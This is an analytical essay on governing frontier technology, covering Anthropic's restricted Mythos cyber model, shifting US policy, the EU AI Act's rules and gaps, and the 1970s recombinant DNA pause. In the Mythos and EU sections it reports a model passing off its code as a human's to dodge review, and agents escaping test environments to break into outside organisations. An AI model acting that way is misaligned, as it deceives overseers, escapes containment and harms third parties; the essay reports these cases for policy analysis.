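On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities that the report describes in detail without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anybody crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed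 for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking program, and it attributes the model's cyber skills to its strength in programming and reasoning. This makes it hard for a developer to leave out the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to repair it, since both require much the same skill at finding flaws.

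Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in widely shared code. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

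Anthropic's restriction had a more definite purpose than OpenAI's in 2019. Delaying GPT-2 gave people time to discuss fake text, but no software update could make readers less likely to believe it. With Mythos, the delay let engineers repair particular flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic expected that time to be short because it thought other developers would soon reach the same level. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

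### Better at exploiting flaws, perhaps not much better at finding them

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two steps an attacker needs to complete, discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit. Developing an exploit means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take control of a computer.

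For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmark tests into one index so that it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It then drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend predicted for about seven months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

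Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion: some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and several older tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models. Epoch AI's interval runs from three to thirteen months. Even three months is a real jump, but the two ends of the interval would give defenders very different amounts of time.

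The evidence on discovery is much weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The new model's power may explain the increase, but Project Glasswing also gave these organisations a large computing budget for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw somebody has already found is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

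Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, also suggest a modest gain. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before they got access to Mythos Preview, which then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that older models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left for any tool to find, in which case the result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on less thoroughly checked code.

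Epoch AI thinks the practical improvement in discovery may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. People have to check what a model reports, so a tool that finds no more flaws than its predecessor could still lead to more repairs if it wastes less of engineers' time.

The case for restricting the model was that defenders would use the time to repair flaws, but there is less evidence about repairs than about discoveries. In April Anthropic reported that maintainers had already fixed the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but it was withholding the details of many others until maintainers had fixed them. It promised to publish what it could about the repairs within 90 days. Epoch AI's figures for the 21 organisations cover the number of flaws recorded but not the number repaired. If attackers get a comparable model while many known flaws remain unrepaired, the head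 start will have achieved less than the number of discoveries suggests.

### Warnings as advertising

Many people doubted the April announcement from the start. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, quoted one of them in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. This sceptic wrote that the model "smells overhyped to me" and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic objected that Anthropic was announcing something powerful that outsiders could not evaluate, and that it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

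This suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells AI models benefits when the public believes its latest one is almost too powerful to sell. Anthropic was also selling Mythos Preview to a select group of participants. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they put in and $125 for every million they got back, more than twice what Anthropic later charged for the model's successors.

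But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and outsiders could check parts of this one. Anthropic had published details of some flaws after they were fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but people can use it later to confirm that nobody has changed them. Outside testers supplied other evidence. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but left open whether it was much better at finding flaws. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, made an alarmed video about Mythos within days of the announcement. He later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at fifty-fifty (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

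The damage to public trust is harder to measure. In 2019 The Next Web argued that "too dangerous" headlines hurt research, destroy the credibility of the media and distort politicians' views. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to dismiss the warnings about Mythos seven years later, even though the evidence was far better. Justified warnings can also reduce trust, because if engineers repair the worst flaws in time and no disaster follows, the public sees the same outcome as after a false alarm.

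### The same model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a version. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, but probably few people expected it so soon.

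Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the two products use the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect risky requests. When a classifier detects one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the user is notified and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

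The effect on what the public sees is large but very uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two products, reports that Fable 5 does about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't intervene and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. On one test of complete cyberattacks, Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5 and 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8. Someone who used Fable 5 every day for writing, programming or spreadsheets would get an accurate idea of the model, but if they tried it on hacking to see whether the warnings were justified, they would mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

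A public product can therefore mislead in the way a pilot does, even when millions of people use it. Fable 5's classifiers limit a system that can do more, much as a contract reduced people in Baltimore's aerial pictures to dots. Anthropic could give a customer the missing ability by changing a permission, without further engineering, as it does for Mythos 5. Anyone who stole the weights or found a reliable way around the classifiers would get it too. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a method that would work on any request and found none, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

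Anthropic did publish all this, so a policymaker could learn about the difference from the system card. The public version is now one of several, since in October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for fewer restrictions according to the work they do.

### Washington changes course

American officials were slower to settle on a response. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) traces how their position shifted. In April companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and members of the Trump administration showed interest in restricting such models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must for medicines. After objections from figures close to Silicon Valley, the White House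 settled for a voluntary process, set up by an executive order of 2 June, for companies to share models with the government before releasing them.

Ten days later, and three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW.

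The order remained secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) could rely only on Anthropic's description, which mentioned unspecified "national security authorities". Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government was reacting to a vulnerability that Anthropic said many openly available models shared. Without the text of the order, outsiders cannot judge whether officials were worried about Fable 5 as users encountered it or about what it might do without its safeguards.

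Officials then let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 on a limited basis, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes, and on 30 June they lifted the controls altogether. In three months, the administration had gone from alarm to a voluntary process, then to a near-total shutdown, and back to open access, although the models had changed much less than the policy.

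Leicht and Phillips-Robins blame a lack of preparation. They argue that a government without its own means of testing models will either clamp down when frightened or accept whatever companies release. They also think Mythos was an easy case, because engineers can patch software within weeks, whereas vaccines and other defences against a biological weapon take far longer. The events of June seem to justify their worry about thin evidence, although some of the confusion probably came from disputes within the administration and its poor relations with Anthropic, which better testing would not have fixed.

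### The models nobody outside can use

The Fable 5 system card let outsiders compare the public model with its restricted counterpart, but they cannot make that comparison for models that remain inside the laboratories. Until 7 April, only Anthropic and the partners already testing Mythos Preview could compare it with public models. Anthropic had spent the previous few weeks using it to find thousands of flaws. Anybody who judged the company's abilities by its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have badly underestimated them.

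The gap can also reopen after a release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that more capable models would arrive in the coming months. A company has its next model before its customers do, and that model can cause problems inside the company even if it is never released. Anthropic's system card lists a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that rules about release don't cover the risks of models that companies use only internally.

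They also fear that governments will regulate only what they happen to hear about. If a company found a dangerous biological ability in its next model and didn't have to tell the government, its executives might remember the June shutdown and keep quiet. A sceptic could reply that companies have the opposite incentive, since an alarming announcement is good advertising. Either motive would make a company's account of its unreleased models unreliable.

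Holding a model back also leaves the public judging the technology by the previous product. Howard noticed a version of this problem in 2019, when he wrote that tools remain "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot try them. GPT-2 was a mild case, because anyone with about $100,000 could build a copy and try it. In 2026, a legislator who wants to know what the strongest models can do has to rely largely on the companies that own them.

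## The EU AI Act, from regulating uses to regulating general-purpose models

When Mythos appeared, American officials had no general AI law to apply and used export controls instead. The European Union had the AI Act, but its drafters initially had in mind software built for a single job, such as scoring loan applications. General-purpose models became famous during the negotiations. The Act now has one set of rules for particular uses of AI and another for the models themselves. Lawmakers added the second set late and against strong opposition.

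### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The AI Act began on 21 April 2021 as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the draft and must agree on a final text.

The draft followed the pattern of EU product safety law, in which manufacturers state what a product is for and are responsible for its safety in that use. It defined a system's intended purpose as the use its provider (broadly, the company that sells it under its own name) described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The draft banned a few purposes, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It listed others as high-risk, required some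 systems to be identified as AI, and placed almost no requirements on the rest.

Suppose a company builds a language model into a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, so the company would have had to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, and make sure a person could oversee it. The company would also have had to confirm that the tool met the requirements and register it in an EU database before selling it. If the company put the same model on a website to answer general questions, its main duty would have been to tell people they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious.

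Treating the two so differently makes sense, because a wrong answer about a film does little harm, while a biased ranking can deprive somebody of a job. But the approach relies on the provider to state a purpose, and a model that can do thousands of things doesn't have one in any useful sense. The Commission could have known this at the time, since OpenAI had been offering developers access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, since June 2020, and developers were already using it to write, translate and program.

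### Two and a half years of redrafting

The governments noticed the gap within months and at first widened it. The Council of the European Union's compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose and that selling one would not by itself trigger any of the law's requirements. A company that used such a system for a high-risk purpose would become the provider and take on all the duties. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on such a system would therefore have been responsible for a model it had not trained and probably could not inspect.

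The Council changed direction during 2022, and on 6 December ministers adopted a common position under which general-purpose systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them in high-risk ways. The Commission would decide later how to adapt those requirements. Providers could avoid the requirements if, in good faith, they ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions.

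OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, on 30 November, so it can't have been the reason for this change. Governments had already been trying to deal with general-purpose systems for a year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, writes that the law was originally meant for applications, and that policymakers decided to cover large language models after ChatGPT became popular worldwide. That account is right about duties for the models themselves.

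ChatGPT seems to have changed the politics more than the technology. OpenAI called it a research preview, and it ran on a model from a series that had finished training earlier that year. But millions of people, including legislators, had now tried such a model for themselves. Someone who had used one chatbot to draft a speech, fix a spreadsheet and explain a contract could see why a list of intended purposes would not cover it.

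Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These duties would apply regardless of how the models were used. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test their models, and register them. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

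### The French, German and Italian objection

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish a standard description of each model's abilities and limits and would face no penalties at first.

The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should keep regulating applications. They did not want to impose untested rules on a fast-changing field. They also worried that European developers, chiefly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had far less money than their American rivals to spend on compliance. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates even though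 criminals write malware in them.

Part of this is close to Collingridge's advice. If legislators do not know what a technology will become, a code that its signatories can revise in a few months is easier to correct than a regulation that took three years to negotiate. The governments' focus on applications also had some merit, because it is hard to describe a model's harm without mentioning some use of it.

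The comparison with programming languages is weaker. A language can't do anything until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a model already has abilities that its developer may not have planned, such as the hacking skills of Mythos. The developer is also the only company that can retrain the model. If a thousand firms build products on it and the rules apply only to products, each firm has to deal with the same flaw separately. A law about declared purposes also has little effect on somebody who uses a model to break into computers, because attackers won't declare that purpose.

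Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties for models, and the reluctant governments got a threshold high enough to spare nearly all the models then on the market, probably including every European one. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Every provider of a general-purpose model now has to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act lightens some of these duties for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models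 under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer of the model in the earlier example would have the same duties whether the model ranked job applicants or chatted about films, and the recruitment tool would also have its own rules.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

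The European Commission's *Article 51* places models with "high impact capabilities" in the Act's stricter group. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). This is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability, or a stand-in for it such as training compute, at which extra duties begin.

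A common approximation for the amount of computing is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For each token in the training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer used 17 trillion tokens, although nobody expects the extra two trillion tokens to make a model dangerous.

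A major advantage of compute over a test of ability is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. The Act uses this by requiring the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Few rules in the earlier cases applied to a system before it existed.

Compute is only a rough measure of ability, though, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, calls it just one of the relevant approximations. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed its limits within months of the Act's entry into force. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had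 made from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold. However, the recital counts operations used for generating artificial training data and for fine-tuning, so the total includes the training that teaches a model to reason at length.

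The training compute total excludes the computation a model does when it answers users. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it works through a problem in 50,000 tokens instead of answering in 500, it uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, but its training total stays the same. The total also stays the same when somebody connects the model to a web browser, lets it run its own programs or sets twenty copies to work together, though each of these changes can bring out latent capabilities that the model did not have as a plain chatbot.

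The threshold is only a presumption, so errors in both directions can be corrected. A provider whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) that include the size and quality of the training data. The Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. This is a sensible design for a rule that nobody expected to stay accurate, but it works only if officials notice which small models have become powerful.

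### Model rules in force, use rules postponed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office, which does this work, has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Meta has refused.

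The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 draft, still don't apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Its stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The rules for recruitment tools will now take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

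Regulating uses has been neither quicker nor simpler than regulating models, contrary to what opponents of model rules might have expected. Each high-risk use needs its own standards and supervisors in 27 countries, whereas a small number of companies make the most powerful models and one office supervises them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model rules have hardly been tested yet.

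The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as others if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. It can therefore apply because of what a system can do, even if the provider never intended it. By 2026, lawmakers had thus moved some way beyond intended purpose even in the part of the Act that deals with uses.

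### When a test reaches somebody else's computers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that in its first requests the Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

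On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, lawyers had questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during tests.

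The lawyers' doubt comes from the exemption for research, which first appeared in the Council text of November 2021. That text also exempted general-purpose systems, but lawmakers reversed that exemption and kept the one for research. The 2021 version would have applied the law to product research insofar as it led to a product on the market. The exemption is broader in Recital 25 of the final Act, which excludes such research until the company puts the model on the market or into service.

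The exemption, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition fits an escape badly. An agent that breaks into a real company's servers has reached the real world, but nobody at OpenAI planned to try out an agent on Hugging Face. Read literally, the Act applies to a company that runs a careful test among the public but, oddly, not to one that loses control of a test.

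The Commission has other arguments. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it would be little help to a company testing a model it had already released in Europe. And the code of practice that both companies signed commits them to assess systemic risks over a model's entire life, including development before release. The Commission could therefore treat poor containment as a breach of the duties attached to the model. That seems the most promising route, but it works only if the model later goes on sale.

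### Models that never reach the market

It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments on both sides and calls the question open. Unlike California's law on frontier developers, the Act does not expressly mention internal use. It applies to companies that place a model on the EU market or put an AI system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which could cover a company whose own staff in Europe work with an unreleased model.

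The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers, gives this reading some support. A model can count as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably applies to internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Experiments and training before any internal use would remain outside the Act.

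On this reading, whether the Act applies depends heavily on where the model and its output are used. If OpenAI let engineers in Dublin write software with an unreleased model, the Act might well apply. If only engineers in San Francisco used it, the Commission would probably have to show that the model's output was being used in the EU. The research exception is also hard to apply, because one of the main uses of AI companies' best internal models is developing the next ones. A company could call that scientific research, although its purpose is plainly commercial too.

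Because the AI Act is built around the market, it can probably apply to a model's abilities while the model is still in the laboratory if the developer is preparing to sell it in Europe, and perhaps if the developer's European staff already use it. The Act is much weaker against a model that a company keeps for research in another country, even if that model is the most capable in the world. The Commission has some influence over such a company as long as it wants to sell other models in Europe. But to use that influence, officials first have to know what the model can do, and they learned of the July incident at Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it.

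## Recombinant DNA, judged first by a feared future

Biologists raised the alarm about gene splicing before it had harmed anybody, whereas officials heard of the Hugging Face break-in only after it had happened. In 1974, when the technique had no use outside a laboratory, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop some of the work. People judged gene splicing largely by what it might become, while their first opinions of beepers and bulletin boards came from seeing them in use.

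### Foreign genes in gut bacteria

Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main set of genes. To splice genes, a researcher takes plasmids out of bacteria, cuts them open with an enzyme, and mixes them with pieces of DNA from another species. Some of the loops close with a foreign piece inside. The researcher puts these loops, called recombinant DNA, back into bacteria, which copy them every time they divide. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less in a cell that has thousands (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983), so a bacterium with some frog DNA is still almost entirely a bacterium.

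The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains live in the human gut, and bacteria can pass plasmids to one another. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from SV40 into K-12. SV40 is a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists urged Berg not to do the experiment, and he dropped the plan early in 1972. Many of the first gene splicers had trained as biochemists and knew little about keeping microbes from infecting people, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

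### A pause, then a scale of precautions

In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

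In February 1975, 153 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Berg later recalled that the intense debate turned when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. That meant nobody had to decide whether gene splicing as a whole was safe. The table gives examples from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

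| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
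| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

These ratings were educated guesses. The participants rated monkey DNA riskier than frog DNA because a virus hidden in monkey DNA seemed more likely to infect humans. They said later evidence should move the ratings up or down. They wanted to defer some experiments, including those with genes for toxins and those that involved growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. They also considered the technique's mature form, since they expected that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used it on a large scale.

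The most original precaution came from Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, who proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, included this idea in its guidelines of June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was much like an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment. The weaker strains needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and sunlight and bile harmed them.

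The guidelines were compulsory only for institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, and private companies could still ignore the guidelines.

### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The rules required insect control at every containment level, but one critic said in a debate that the biologists' 50-year-old building was full of small red ants that nobody could get rid of (*Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, The Harvard Crimson, 1976). This was a good objection because it concerned the building where the work would take place, rather than a laboratory as the guidelines said it should be.

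In 1976 the city council called for a pause in P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Talbot reports that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

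### Polyoma virus in mice

In March 1979 Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH published a direct test of the kind of accident that had worried Berg's critics. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. It infects mice so easily that even a little working virus from the bacteria would probably show up. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected the bacteria into others, and later tested the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus.

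None of these mice became infected. Injecting the purified plasmid did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA became infectious again when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid with an enzyme. This control shows that the viral DNA still worked. The mice had stayed healthy because the bacteria did not deliver it in a usable form.

A companion paper, however, reported some infections. The group had also inserted polyoma DNA into a virus that attacks bacteria. When that virus carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, injecting it could infect mice, though far less effectively than polyoma itself. Critics could fairly point out that this route of infection was unknown in nature. The experiments are strong evidence about polyoma in K-12, but weaker evidence about other viruses and hosts. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a single mouse gene to mousepox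 virus, and the new strain killed even some vaccinated mice.

The NIH had already begun to relax its rules. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely, three months before the polyoma papers appeared. The NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months until August 1982, mostly to loosen them. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in similar stages over nine months, though with much weaker tests.

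### What a clean record can show

By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated any hazard. Some who had called for the pause had lost patience long before then. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, was soon calling critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", according to Time's *Doomsday*.

The precautions delayed some experiments by nearly two years, and fitting out Berg's laboratory cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 1978 a Harvard team tried to clone the human insulin gene at a high-containment laboratory in Porton Down, a British military research site, and failed. A group working with Genentech, a new company, built the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest requirements, and had bacteria making human insulin that same year. The rules therefore affected who succeeded, but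 they can't have delayed insulin much, since bacteria were making it only four years after Berg's letter.

Scientists also used the time well. They bred weaker bacteria, tested K-12 and ran the polyoma experiments, and the officials in charge acted on the results. Some of this could have happened sooner. In 1975 two British microbiologists published tests in which people swallowed K-12, and the bacteria disappeared from their guts within days. If the Asilomar organisers had brought in more infectious disease specialists, they might have needed less caution.

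The lack of accidents is poor evidence of whether gene splicing was safe in itself or was made safe by containment. Suppose that without precautions one experiment in 100,000 would have caused an outbreak, and that containment cut the risk a thousandfold. A million contained experiments would then cause 0.01 outbreaks on average, so there would be a 99 per cent chance of seeing none. If gene splicing had been perfectly safe, that chance would have been 100 per cent, which is almost the same.

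A record without outbreaks is more informative once the precautions are gone. On the same assumptions, a million experiments without containment would cause ten outbreaks on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. Decades of routine work with K-12 under ordinary conditions are therefore good evidence that the original fear about it was exaggerated. They are weak evidence about experiments with dangerous pathogens, which laboratories still conduct under containment.

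The fear seems to have been too great, but the decision to pause seems reasonable. In 1974 nobody had good data on whether K-12 could spread altered genes, and laboratory accidents were a real danger. The year before, a technician had caught smallpox at a London laboratory, and two people had died in the outbreak that followed. A short pause was also easy to reverse, and Collingridge recommended reversible choices for decisions made in ignorance.

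### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or whether the research should go ahead. Peterson notes that fear of such weapons had been fading because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress on a ban. But in the same period the Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons programme, whose scientists later used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The meeting spent its time on accidents, which turned out to be less likely than people feared, when deliberate misuse was already beginning. Asilomar could hardly have stopped a secret state programme, but its narrow agenda made the problem look more like one of laboratory technique than it was.

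The organisers invited scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric because they expected industrial production to be the most hazardous use. But the organisers did not settle who should own or profit from the technique. Stanford had applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Later critics have argued that a voluntary pause like the one in 1974 would be much harder to arrange in a field where companies are already competing.

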